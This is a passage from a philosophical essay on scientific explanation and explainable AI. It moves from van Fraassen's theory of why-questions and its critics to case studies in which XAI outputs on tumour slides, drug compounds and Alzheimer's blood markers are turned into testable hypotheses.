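P is the **topic**, the fact that the conductor is warped. X is the **contrast class**, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The person asking may want to know why this conductor is warped rather than that one, or why it is warped rather than straight. R is the **relevance relation**, which an answer must bear to the topic and the contrast class, and it fixes the kind of reason she wants. She may want the events that led up to the warping, or the standing conditions that made it possible, such as a strong magnetic field. If she thinks the conductor is meant to be bent, she may be asking what the bend is for.

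The topic of a why-question does not settle the relevance relation, which is the kind of reason being asked for. If someone asks why blood circulates through the body, we can answer that the heart pumps it or that the blood brings oxygen to the tissues.

A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives it is committed to P and A being true and the other members of X being false. The word "because" means only that A bears the relation R to the topic and its contrasts. Van Fraassen imagines being asked why he got up at seven. If the question is about the events leading up to it, he can answer that the milkman's clatter woke him. If it is about his motive, he has to say that he had no particular reason, even though the clatter woke him.

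In the theory, whether a question arises depends on the background knowledge K, which consists of the theories and facts that people accept in the context. K must imply that the topic is true and its alternatives are false, and it must not rule out every relevant answer. It makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has a disease if both have it, and the right response is to correct the question. But a question can arise when nobody knows the answer, since K need not include it.

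Van Fraassen then ranks the answers. He considers how probable A is given K, and how far A favours the topic over its alternatives. The second judgement cannot use the whole of K, because K already includes the fact that the topic is true, so no answer could make the topic more probable. It has to use a part of K, written K(Q), that does not imply that the topic is true. Van Fraassen admits that he can say little about how to choose this part, and he leaves the choice to context.

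An answer can favour the topic without making it likely. In one of his examples, ten of a thousand possible outcomes, including the topic, start with a probability of 0.099 each. The answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.090 but lowers the other nine to less than 0.001, so the topic is now far more probable than any of them.

We also compare A with other answers to the same question. Suppose a university that admits a smaller share of women than of men turns Janet down. Her sex seems to explain this. However, each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women tend to apply to the departments that admit the fewest people. Once we know that Janet applied to study history, her sex makes no further difference:

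P(rejected | history and woman) = P(rejected | history)

The department "screens off" her sex, so it is the more telling answer. Van Fraassen was less confident about this way of ranking answers than about the rest of the theory. He thought the account of questions alone could solve the traditional problems, including that of the flagpole and its shadow.

### The tower and the shadow

He makes the point about direction with a story. A guest is having tea on the terrace of an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the shadow of a tower moves towards them. The guest asks why the tower must have such a long shadow. The Chevalier replies that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette, and that he made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. The tower's height, the course of the sun and the laws of trigonometry determine the shadow's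 length.

That night a maid tells the guest a different story. She says the tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, and "that is why the tower had to be so high". The Chevalier had used the tower's height to explain its shadow. With the change of context, the direction of explanation appears to have reversed, so that the shadow explains the height.

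In a 1987 essay reprinted in Salmon's *Causality and Explanation*, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon object that the maid derives the tower's height from what the Chevalier wanted and what he knew about light, not from the shadow. Given that wish and knowledge, he would build a tower of the height he thought would do what he wanted, and it would still be that high today. The explanation depends on his wish for a shadow, not on an actual shadow, so it would be just as good if clouds had covered the sun every evening since 1930 and there had been no shadow at sunset.

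The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers another reading, in which the maid gives a functional explanation by saying what the height was for. On either reading, the two stories show that a change of context can change the kind of answer people want, but not that a shadow can cause a tower to have its height.

### Can anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon's main objection is that van Fraassen places no formal limits on the relevance relation, so any truth can count as explaining any other. For example, the topic could be that a window broke, and the contrast that it stayed whole. Because a relation in logic is just a set of pairs, we can choose a relevance relation R that pairs the statement that Paris is in France with this topic and contrast class, and pairs no other true statement with them. The question then has exactly one direct answer, which is that the window broke,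 rather than staying whole, because Paris is in France.

One might hope that such answers would at least rank badly. But Kitcher and Salmon construct one that gets full marks. Let a statement B bear the relation R to the topic whenever B logically implies the topic. Let A be any truth we like, and let Z be the statement that at least one of the alternatives to P is true. Now take

B = A and P and not-Z

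In the example, B is the proposition that Paris is in France, that the window broke and that it did not stay whole. All of this is in our background knowledge, so B is as probable as a statement can be. It implies the topic and rules out the alternative, so it favours the topic as much as possible. No other answer can screen it off. B is therefore a perfect answer by van Fraassen's criteria, and the location of Paris is part of it.

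B is a bad answer because it includes the fact we wanted to explain. But van Fraassen excludes this fact only from K(Q), not from the answer. To exclude answers like B, we would have to say which relations are acceptable, and Kitcher and Salmon think his theory doesn't do this.

Kitcher and Salmon's more realistic example is the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than at some other time. The relevance relation is astral influence, and the answer describes the positions of the stars and planets at his birth. This description may be true and come from the best modern astronomy, so it doesn't conflict with accepted science. It may even favour the topic if we use the probabilities of someone who believes in astrology. Kitcher and Salmon think we should reject the question because the stars have no such influence.

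The obvious remedy is to require that R be a genuine relevance relation, but Kitcher and Salmon argue that van Fraassen could not accept any restriction strong enough to stop "anything goes". It would commit him, they argue, to saying that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting the observations. Van Fraassen thinks that science aims only at theories that fit everything we can observe, and that explaining is one of the things people do with such theories.

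### Limits on context

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen did restrict relevance, though not in his formal definitions. He wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors are candidates, and the questioner's interests then determine which of them are relevant. Science does not recognise astral influence, so van Fraassen can reject the question about Kennedy as firmly as his critics do, and he need not rank the answers to it.

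They illustrate this with a study in which only one subject in a group developed lung cancer. Jane accepts a biomedical theory that links smoking to the disease, and explains the case by saying that the subject smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick insists that smoking is irrelevant. If his only source for this is his tarot reader, he cannot reject the question and can only say that he doesn't know the answer. To reject it, he would need a scientific theory on which smoking makes no difference.

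This stops the questioner from choosing just any relation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a scientific explanation then becomes little more than an answer that uses current science and a currently approved relevance relation. This is no help when scientists accept a model but disagree about whether it explains, as they might with a model of sand ripples. What people accept as relevant can also differ from what is relevant. People who smoked heavily in 1900 got lung cancer because they smoked, whatever doctors believed at the time. Lloyd and Anderson answer that we can only use our theories to determine what is objectively relevant. That seems right about how we find out, but it does not follow that accepting a theory makes an explanation correct.

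Another remedy is to define relevance. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) keeps the emphasis on what people want to know but defines relevance by causation, understood in terms of what would happen if someone intervened. It suggests that a follower of van Fraassen could do the same. Van Fraassen inferred that explanations have no common core from N. R. Hanson's example of a death on the road. A doctor might blame bleeding, a lawyer the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the bend. But all four could be causes of the same death, so the example is compatible with a single relevance relation, with each person selecting a different cause. This remedy suits philosophers who think all explanations are causal better than pluralists who want to keep non-causal ones.

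Christopher Pincock's 2018 proposal allows for many relevance relations but gives context only a small role. Context selects the contrast in a question, and the type of contrast determines what type of relation an answer must cite. If we ask why a walker failed to cross every bridge in Königsberg exactly once although she managed it in another town, we seem to need an answer about the arrangement of the bridges. If we ask why she set out from the north bank rather than the south, we are more likely to want a cause.

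Contrasts may not always settle which explanation is wanted. Someone who asks why blood circulates rather than standing still could want to know about the heart's pumping or about the supply of oxygen. A defender of Pincock's approach could say that these two requests involve different contrasts once we spell them out. Van Fraassen would reply that the contrasts can be the same, and that this is why he made relevance a separate part of the question.

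Räz accepts a moderate dependence on context, in which the situation helps to determine what someone is asking and which information is useful to them. The type of model, the field it is used in, the audience and the purpose can all matter. He rejects a radical dependence, in which context also determines what counts as an admissible answer, so that even the questioner's mood might decide whether an explanation is good. His examples come from machine learning, where people can often check the answer.

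### Questions about a refused loan

Räz begins with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If we stress "Adam", a good answer might be that nobody else was there. If we stress "apple", it might be that there was also pie but Adam was on a diet. Räz then analyzes a model's decision about a person in the same way.

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant's yearly income minus twice their yearly debt payments is at least 20,000 euros. An applicant earns 35,000 euros a year and pays 9,000 towards her debts. This gives 35,000 − 18,000 = 17,000, so the model refuses her.

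She could begin with the open question "why did I get this prediction?" In principle this covers everything that led to the refusal, including the data, the training and the decision to use a model at all. She could narrow it to "why did the model refuse me rather than approve me?", which is about what separates refusals from approvals. She could narrow it further by requesting a counterfactual explanation, "which inputs close to mine would the model have approved?" Either an income of 38,000 or debt payments of 7,500 would have been enough. She is no longer asking why, but Räz counts this as a request for an explanation because the answer tells her about the features that matter to the decision.

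She can also ask which input the model used. Suppose the bank recorded debt payments of 9,000 when she pays 6,000. The correct figure would have given her 23,000, and the model would have approved the loan. Finally, she can ask which model produced the decision, and then why the bank chose it over another. A model that subtracted debt payments only once would have given her 26,000 and approved the loan even with the wrong figure.

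Many researchers in XAI would say that all of her why-questions are contrastive. *Explainable AI* (2017) reports that most philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists who work on explanation think that someone who asks "why P?" always has some unstated alternative in mind. The alternative helps determine which answers are relevant, though a computer system may have difficulty identifying it.

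Räz disagrees. The open question about the prediction names no alternative, but if the model is simple enough, we can answer it in full by describing the model, at least as far as the model is concerned. The bank could give the applicant its formula, and she could then work out what would have happened with any other income or debt, without needing a separate answer for each contrast. The question of which input the model used is not contrastive either, but its answer gives part of the reason for the refusal.

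A defender of the contrastive view can reply that the applicant obviously has approval in mind as the alternative, and that a request for her recorded data is not a why-question. This may be partly a dispute about what to call a contrast. Räz also has an argument that does not depend on that dispute, which is that a contrast limits the acceptable answers and so can exclude what most needs explaining. When the applicant asks which nearby inputs would have been approved, she takes the model for granted and asks how she would have to be different. If the problem is that the model counts debts twice for no good reason, even an accurate answer will direct her attention to her own finances rather than to the bank's choice.

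Contrasts are still useful, and Räz's remedy includes more of them, between one model and another or one set of data and another. But it matters who chooses them. If the bank's software explains a decision only by changes to the applicant's income and debts, the bank has already decided which question she can ask.

Someone can also ask the right question and get an answer they cannot follow. Räz considers giving laypeople a sketch of the expert's explanation. The sketch may mislead them if they aren't told what it leaves out, but listing every omission would bring back the detail it was meant to spare them. He suggests having an expert explain the differences between the sketch and the full explanation that matter for a particular person's goals, which would work better but cost more.

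### What context can and cannot decide

People who say that explanation depends on context may mean that context determines which question is being asked, what form the answer should take, or whether an answer is correct. These claims are easy to confuse. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) argues that an "enticing" view, on which context selects both the contrast and the relevance relation, is flawed.

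It is hard to deny that context selects the question, and monists can accept this. One physicist may want to understand why starlight bends near the sun, and another why light knocks electrons out of metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this difference in interests doesn't threaten a general theory of explanation. A difference in contrasts doesn't either, because contrasts only specify more exactly what someone wants explained.

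A stronger claim is that **context selects the form of the answer**. Two people can ask about the same fact with the same alternatives in mind, and one may want a mechanism while the other wants a function or a derivation. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) applies this idea to XAI by treating van Fraassen's relevance relation as part of a specification of the explanation a user wants. Its version of the relation involves "no notion of truth", so it can be used to choose the kind of explanation but not to check whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

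The claim that **context decides correctness** is much more controversial. Besold and Uckelman (2018) come fairly close to it in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*. They imagine someone asking why a car is red. Possible answers are that it reflects light of certain wavelengths, that somebody painted it red, that nobody painted it blue, that red is the owner's favourite colour, and that the dealer had no other cars. They think each answer could be an explanation in one situation and not in another. In their view, an explanation must suit the purpose of the question and help the hearer act in a more informed way, but it only has to be approximately true.

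But the example does not show that context makes an answer correct. All five statements could be true at once, and a physics teacher and a car dealer would just choose different ones. If the owner's favourite colour is green, the answer about favourite colours is wrong in any conversation. Even Besold and Uckelman's requirement of approximate truth applies whatever the hearer's purposes are.

In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues use van Fraassen's philosophy to separate an explanation's fit with a model's outputs from the user's preferences. They treat an opaque model as something to build a scientific theory about. Their algorithm, CoBoT, summarises the model's behaviour in rules that assign an output to a range of values, such as incomes between two limits. The rules must agree with every output observed so far and predict new cases well enough,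 and the algorithm revises a rule when a new observation contradicts it. The user's preferences, for instance for shorter rules, are considered only after these requirements are met. Rules that agree with the outputs may still misdescribe how the model reaches them, so the algorithm also restricts each rule to the features that another XAI method marks as important, which helps only if that method is right.

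Type I pluralism requires only that different questions can call for different kinds of answer. Type II pluralism also requires that a single phenomenon can have several genuine relevance relations, such as one to a cause and another to a function. Context can then determine which of these to cite. On van Fraassen's definition, two people who want answers based on different relevance relations are strictly asking different questions, but they can still be asking about the same phenomenon, which is enough for type II pluralism.

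Neither version requires context to decide whether an explanation is correct, and pluralists have good reason to deny that it does. If context did decide this, even the location of Paris could explain a broken window, and it would be trivial that a phenomenon can have several explanations. The refused applicant may prefer to hear about nearby inputs, the bank's formula or the figures in her file, depending on what she plans to do next. But if the bank tells her that an income of 36,000 would have been enough, the bank is wrong, because the model would still have refused her.

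## How does background knowledge decide what counts as an explanation?

The loan applicant can check the bank's answer because she is asking about a formula. Scientists who use AI models usually want to understand something outside the model, such as why a protein folds or why a drug has two effects. XAI methods return heatmaps or lists of numbers, which don't directly answer such questions. What these outputs explain, if anything, depends on what else people know.

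Boge and Mosig give the example of AlphaFold2, a network that DeepMind built to predict a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. It learned from about 170,000 known structures and does very well at a task that scientists had failed to solve for half a century, but it provides no mechanism by which proteins fold. It also outputs a confidence score for each part of a structure. In 2022 Guo and colleagues compared these scores with simulations of moving proteins and found that they could interpret the scores as a measure of how flexible each part is. Without the simulations, they could have interpreted the scores only as the model's confidence.

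### From an output to a tested hypothesis

According to Boge and Mosig, an XAI output is a simplified representation of something the model has extracted from its data, and is usually not an explanation by itself. Researchers combine it with their domain knowledge to form an explanatory hypothesis, a claim about the world that could play a central part in an explanation on at least one of the philosophical accounts. They then have to test the hypothesis.

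For Boge and Mosig, background knowledge turns an output into a possible answer in the first place, whereas in van Fraassen's theory it helps to determine whether a question arises and how good an answer is. A pathologist can draw conclusions about tissue from a heatmap laid over a picture of it, while most other people would see only coloured patches. Boge and Mosig therefore call an output interpretable if scientists can easily draw inferences from it, whether or not laypeople can. They don't think this dependence on background knowledge is peculiar to XAI, since scientists have to interpret any model before it helps them understand anything.

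The demand for a test comes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who wrote in 2009 that explanations without testable predictions are "scientifically suspect". Boge and Mosig compare untested explanations from XAI with "just-so stories" in evolutionary biology. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that some biologists looked for a use behind every trait, and that with enough effort one can always make one up. Boge and Mosig conclude that biologists can keep explaining traits by their usefulness but should test each such explanation separately. Similarly, a hypothesis based on an XAI output should be precise enough for people to say what result would count against it.

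The test also needs new data. Developers normally test a model against labels from the same experiment that supplied the training data. An oddity in that experiment can therefore affect the model, the XAI output and the test.

Testability is a condition for accepting an explanation, not for being one. A hypothesis that nobody can test might still be true, and it would then explain the phenomenon. But we couldn't distinguish it from a story that merely fits the facts.

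### A measure of explanatory power

To describe what a good test looks like, Boge and Mosig use a measure of explanatory power that Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger defended in 2011. Let H be a hypothesis, E some evidence, and B the background. Then

power(E, H | B) = [P(H | E and B) − P(H | not-E and B)] / [P(H | E and B) + P(H | not-E and B)]

The measure compares how probable a hypothesis H is if E, the fact to be explained, is true with how probable H is if E is false. These probabilities are a rational person's degrees of belief. The measure equals 1 if H explains E perfectly, 0 if H is irrelevant to E, and −1 if H would perfectly explain the absence of E.

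An invented example shows how much can depend on background knowledge. Suppose Shapley values show that a bank's model sharply lowers its estimates for applicants from one district (output E), and let H be the hypothesis that a factory there cut wages two years ago. Before seeing the output, an analyst at the bank gives H a probability of 0.2 and E 0.3.

If she believes hardly any of the bank's borrowers work at the factory, she will think the output is equally likely with or without a wage cut. Then P(H | E and B) and P(H | not-E and B) are both 0.2, and the power is 0.

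Now suppose she knows instead that most borrowers in the district work there. She thinks the output has a probability of 0.9 if the factory cut wages and 0.15 if it did not. The overall probability of E is still 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3, but now

P(H | E and B) = (0.2 × 0.9) / 0.3 = 0.6

P(H | not-E and B) = (0.2 × 0.1) / 0.7 ≈ 0.029

power(E, H | B) ≈ (0.6 − 0.029) / (0.6 + 0.029) ≈ 0.91

The Shapley values are the same in both cases. Only her knowledge of where the borrowers work is different.

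High explanatory power does not make a hypothesis true. In the example, there is still a 40% chance that the factory never cut wages. The measure also doesn't distinguish explanations from mere correlations. Given the angle of the sun, the length of a flagpole's shadow has an explanatory power close to 1 for the pole's height, because each length nearly determines the other. Boge and Mosig require that a hypothesis could count as an explanation under one of the established accounts, but those include derivation from laws, so the shadow's length qualifies.

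The measure is more useful for choosing between rivals. Suppose H and H′ both explain the observations so far but cannot both be true. A good test looks for evidence that H would explain almost perfectly and whose absence H′ would explain almost perfectly. Such evidence is nearly certain if H is true and nearly impossible if H′ is. For example, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen moving erratically on water. Either a vital force in living matter or forces in the water could have explained this. When he saw lifeless material move in the same way, he could rule out the vital force.

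### Heatmaps of tumours

In *A Framework for Falsifiable Explanations of Machine Learning Models*, Schuhmacher, Schörner, Mosig and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this sort on tissue from patients with bowel cancer. They scanned thin slices of tissue with an infrared microscope, which takes 427 measurements at every point, far more than anyone could inspect by eye. They then trained a network to distinguish cancerous samples from cancer-free ones. The network gives each point in the image an activation between 0 and 1, and pools these values to classify the image. The activations form a heatmap of the points that count towards a diagnosis of cancer, although the training labels applied only to whole samples.

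Cancerous samples contain tumour and the others do not, so it was natural to suppose that the highlighted areas were tumour. This knowledge had already influenced the network's design. Without a limit, the network could have succeeded in training by highlighting every cancerous image in full, so the researchers rewarded it for highlighting between 5% and 95% of each one.

Boge and Mosig mention a rival hypothesis, that the network had merely picked out bright pixels. Re-examining the image would not settle the matter, but infrared microscopy leaves the tissue unaltered. Schuhmacher and colleagues therefore stained three of the slices with the dyes pathologists normally use, and a pathologist marked the tumour and the tissue associated with it. To compare the highlighted area A with the marked area M, they used the Dice score:

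Dice = 2 × (area shared by A and M) / (area of A + area of M)

The score is 1 if the areas coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. It was above 0.5 for all three slices, which Schuhmacher and colleagues considered good agreement. They also report that the highlighted area always lay inside the marked one, in which case a score of 0.5 means that the network highlighted only a third of what the pathologist marked. The test is therefore good evidence that the highlighted tissue is tumour-related, but not that the network finds all such tissue. The researchers attribute the difference between the two areas partly to the difficulty of marking tissue on slides of this type.

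They also trained a network on images of already stained tissue. They point out that the stain cannot serve as a second experiment in that case, because the network learned from it.

Boge and Mosig conclude that the tumour hypothesis explains why the network calls a sample cancerous, but not what makes tissue become cancerous. The test does go beyond the model, since it examines the tissue itself, and researchers could extend it by cutting out the highlighted areas and looking for mutations.

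### A mechanism that was already known

Heatmaps can also support an explanation of the disease. In some bowel cancers, the genes for repairing mismatched DNA are defective, so errors accumulate in short repeated stretches of DNA called microsatellites. Some of the altered genes provoke an immune reaction, which draws immune cells called lymphocytes into the tumour. Doctors want to identify these microsatellite-unstable cancers because the instability helps predict whether immunotherapy will work.

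In *Transformer-based biomarker prediction from colorectal cancer histology*, Wagner, Reisenbüchler and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect the instability in ordinary stained slides. They used tissue from more than 13,000 patients, and in one group of patients kept out of training, the network detected 99% of the unstable cancers. They then made heatmaps showing how much each small patch of a slide counted for or against instability. In an unstable tumour, the maps highlighted a region full of mucus, which pathologists already associated with instability.

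Two pathologists also examined 160 patches that had contributed heavily, from 40 patients with especially high or low scores. They found mucus in 40% of the patches that counted towards instability and in only 10% of those that counted against it. Lymphocytes, also expected from the known mechanism, appeared in similar shares of the two groups (28% and 20%). Wagner and colleagues concluded that the model had learned relevant concepts and had "a high degree of explainability".

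In this case the explanation is about the world. Defective DNA repair explains why the tumour looks the way it does, and so why a network can recognise it. But Boge and Mosig point out that almost all of the explanation comes from background knowledge. Biologists already knew the mechanism, and the heatmap makes sense only given that knowledge. The mechanism predicts that such regions should identify unstable cancers, but the researchers used this prediction to construct the explanation, so it cannot also serve as a test. They could check only whether the network relied on features that pathologists already recognised. To test something new about the disease, they would have needed a heatmap that highlighted a feature the accepted mechanism does not include.

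### Caffeine and two proteins

In *Explainable machine learning predictions of dual-target compounds reveal characteristic structural features*, Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath (2021) investigated what enables some chemical compounds to act on two proteins. Such compounds can make good drugs, but chemists have mostly found them by luck. One pair of proteins they studied was monoamine oxidase B, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine and similar substances, and the A2A adenosine receptor. The data included 52 compounds known to act on both and 5,498 known to act on only one.

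A random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, learned to distinguish the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 95%. Balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight regardless of size. When the model was applied to compounds for a different pair of proteins, accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. The features it relied on were therefore specific to the first pair.

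Each feature described an atom and its neighbours up to two bonds away. For every dual-target compound that the model classified correctly, Feldmann and colleagues took the five features with the highest Shapley values. They then selected the ten that occurred most often across these compounds and marked them on drawings of the molecules. In many compounds, the marked fragments overlapped to form the outline of caffeine. In some others, which contained no caffeine, the fragments formed part of a different ring.

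Combined with general knowledge of how a compound's structure affects what it binds to, this result suggests a hypothesis about the world, namely that the caffeine part causes a compound to act on both proteins. The researchers found in the literature that chemists had already observed caffeine derivatives acting on both. When they repeated the analysis for monoamine oxidase B and a third protein, the Shapley values pointed to another structure, coumarin, and they again found an earlier study that confirmed it.

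Boge and Mosig consider this a full example of their account because the explanation is about the compounds rather than the model, the output fits into existing chemistry, and there was a further test. They stress that the caffeine derivatives in the earlier study were clearly distinct from the compounds that Feldmann and colleagues analysed. The difference matters because the training data came from ChEMBL, a public database compiled largely from published research. If both studies had covered the same compounds, the literature would have confirmed only what the model had learned from it.

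The evidence for a *cause* is weaker. Caffeine was present in 27 of the 52 dual-target compounds and in 135 of the 5,498 others. If we treat these shares as probabilities, the presence of caffeine explains dual activity with a power of

(0.519 − 0.025) / (0.519 + 0.025) ≈ 0.91

But we would get the same figure if some other part of the molecule were the real cause and caffeine merely tended to accompany it. Boge and Mosig suggest altering the caffeine part and checking whether the compound still acts on both proteins. If that is impractical, chemists could compare large and varied groups of compounds with and without caffeine.

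Lamens and Bajorath (2023), in *Explaining Multiclass Compound Activity Predictions Using Counterfactuals and Shapley Values*, looked for small modifications to compounds that reverse a model's prediction. Such a result shows which features of a compound affect the prediction, but a chemist would have to make the modified compound and measure its effects to find out which features affect its activity against the proteins. Bajorath (2025), in *From scientific theory to duality of predictive artificial intelligence models*, warns that studies using XAI often fail to distinguish between explaining a model, interpreting it and establishing a cause.

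### Does the background do all the work?

One could object that XAI outputs contribute nothing of their own in these cases. Researchers already believe something about cancer or chemistry, find it in the output, and take this as confirmation. If the output had looked different, they might have matched it to a different belief.

Researchers often support a model's explanation by showing that it matches what was already known. In *Machine learning–guided multimodal profiling defines perturbed immune states* (2026), part of the evidence that a model uses real biology is that 22 of its 40 most important genes were already known as prognostic markers in one of four cancers. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of 40 randomly chosen genes would also be known markers for those cancers. In *A Self-Supervised Pre-Trained Transformer Model for Accurate Genomic Prediction of Swine Phenotypes*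 (2025), a model of piglet mortality gave great weight to a region on chromosome 13, and the paper cites as support earlier studies that linked stillbirths to chromosomes 5 and 13. Pigs have only 19 pairs of chromosomes, so a match at the level of whole chromosomes could easily be a coincidence.

In terms of the measure, E may be quite probable even if H is false. A plausible heatmap is weak evidence that a model reasons well if a bad model would often produce one too. Wagner and colleagues describe two unstable cancers that their network wrongly classified as stable, although the heatmaps still highlighted relevant tissue.

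Using beliefs to choose between outputs is worse. *Patient classification using single-cell RNA-sequencing data with deep learning convolutional neural networks* (2026) compares two XAI methods applied to models of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It prefers Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps, to SHAP because the genes Grad-CAM highlights are "far more relevant" to the disease. But a model can predict well by relying on something irrelevant to the disease, such as differences in how laboratories processed their samples. A faithful method would then highlight irrelevant genes, and researchers who selected outputs for their relevance would discard the one that revealed the problem.

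An output such as a heatmap can confirm what people already believed and still be useful if the question is about the model. Wagner and colleagues found that differences between slide scanners affected how well their network worked on new patients, so it was worth checking that the network relied on tumour tissue and not on some peculiarity of the images. But it would be a mistake to count a heatmap used for that check as new evidence about cancer.

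The caffeine study partly answers the objection. General chemistry implies that some part of a molecule may be responsible for its effects, but not which part. The Shapley values picked out caffeine, and the literature search could have turned up nothing. The output therefore narrowed the possibilities more than background knowledge alone did. The answer is only partial because other chemists had already found the effect of caffeine derivatives on both proteins, so anyone who knew their work learned little about these compounds.

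The study's results suggest a better test of the hypothesis. The model classified nearly all of the 135 supposedly single-target compounds with caffeine as dual-target. These count as errors, but Feldmann and colleagues suspect that many of the compounds had never been tested against both proteins. They found reports that 17 of them were active against the second protein, though too weakly to meet the study's threshold. If chemists tested the other 118 and found that most act on both proteins, they would confirm something that nobody knew when the model was trained. Finding that few do would count against the hypothesis.

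### Learning something new from a model

The objection would be much weaker if interpreting a model led to an unexpected discovery. Results so far are mixed. MIT News reported in 2025 that MIT researchers had examined models trained on protein sequences and found features that mostly corresponded to known protein families and functions. One of the researchers hoped that more powerful models would eventually reveal new biology. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that two models of single cells contain organised knowledge but little about how genes regulate one another. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) concludes more generally that such research interprets "the *model*, not the *world*".

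A result from January 2026 comes closer to a discovery. The company Prima Mente had trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA, including the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. Researchers expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA, which earlier studies had linked to the disease. The trade publication GEN described Pleiades as a model that analyses changes in methylation.

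*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that the length of the fragments mattered most to the diagnosis. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, broke down the model's internal activity into features and calculated how much each contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Earlier studies had not linked fragment length to Alzheimer's, though researchers had already used it to detect cancer.

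To test the idea without relying on Pleiades, Goodfire built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. The training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. From 2,478 candidate measurements, the researchers kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. They then tested the classifier on 25 people from a different study. It scored 0.78, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person (guessing would score 0.5). Classifiers based only on methylation or on the cells that the fragments came from scored 0.55 and 0.54. A combination of all three scored 0.84, but only 0.51 on Parkinson's data, which suggests that it was not simply detecting general damage to the nervous system.

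Background knowledge clearly did not determine the explanation by itself here, since it pointed to methylation rather than fragment length. It still contributed a good deal, because knowledge of how DNA wraps around proteins in the cell and research on cancer both helped Goodfire decide which lengths to measure. The test on the new group was also a real one, because the classifier would probably have failed if fragment length had predicted the disease only through some peculiarity of the first study.

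With only 25 people, however, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so the data do not firmly establish that fragment length is the better predictor. Goodfire also acknowledges that the lengths may be correlated with something other than the disease process. The company's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model. So far the finding is about what predicts Alzheimer's, and an explanation would also have to show how the disease changes fragment lengths.

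*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating any mechanism found in a model as a candidate hypothesis about the world, and testing its predictions without the model where possible. An earlier study of RNA splicing, in which cells cut pieces out of RNA and join up the rest, gives an example of such testing. According to Lab Manager, the researchers designed a network to be interpretable from the start, and it indicated that a small hairpin-shaped fold in the RNA reduces splicing. They then confirmed this through experiments on RNA. The network incorporated what biologists already knew about splicing, but that knowledge could not guarantee how the RNA would behave.

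## Why do kinds of explanation and XAI methods not pair off one to one?

Choosing an XAI method would be easy if each one produced a single kind of explanation, such as a mechanism or a derivation from laws. Several philosophers have tried to match kinds of explanation with methods, or with ways of describing a model.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that four traditional accounts of explanation apply to neural networks as they do to anything else scientists study. Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, connects Salmon's account to the information bottleneck, a mathematical theory of what networks learn. Schuster and Boge discuss both proposals and add others, some involving symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*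 (2025) defines the study of a network's internal parts as a search for causal-mechanistic explanations that evidence could refute.

| Kind of explanation | Suggested counterpart | What it would explain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation from laws | A full list of a network's weights, together with the input | One output | Erasmus and colleagues |
| Derivation from laws | Symbolic regression on a network's inner layers | A law-like pattern that the network has found | Schuster and Boge |
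| Statistical relevance | The information bottleneck | Why networks do well on new data | Räz |
| Functional | Symbolic regression that uses a network to compress data | The network's ability to reproduce a relation between quantities | Schuster and Boge |
| Causal | Counterfactual analysis | What would have changed an output | Schuster and Boge |
| Mechanistic | The study of internal parts | How the parts produce the network's behaviour | *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* |

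Derivation from laws already has two counterparts here, and symbolic regression appears twice.

The table has no row for unification or for van Fraassen's theory, which Schuster and Boge regard as conditions on explanations in general rather than as further types. An explanation can contain a law, a cause or a mechanism, but whether it unifies depends on how it fits with other explanations. For example, one pattern that covers thousands of a bank's refusals unifies them better than a separate story for each. Similarly, explanations of every kind answer a question in some context. Kitcher and van Fraassen might not accept such a modest role for their ideas, since each offered a theory of explanation as a whole. But even on their theories, it would make little sense to look for the one method that unifies or the one that depends on context.

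### Four explanations of one network

Erasmus and colleagues use a network that grades breast density in mammograms. Dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. Researchers trained the network on 41,479 images, and in a clinic it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time across four grades.

We derive one grading from laws by listing the network's structure, its weights (the numbers that determine how strongly one node affects the next), the pixel values, and the rule that an image goes to the most probable class, then deducing the grade from them. A statistical explanation uses facts about the training and the data to show that the network's gradings are probably accurate. A causal explanation follows the signals from node to node. A mechanistic explanation describes the nodes and layers, what each does, and how the process starts and ends.

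These explanations are less varied than they look. The statistical one explains the network's accuracy, while the derivation explains a single grading. The causal and mechanistic ones have the same explanandum, but they describe much the same nodes and signals.

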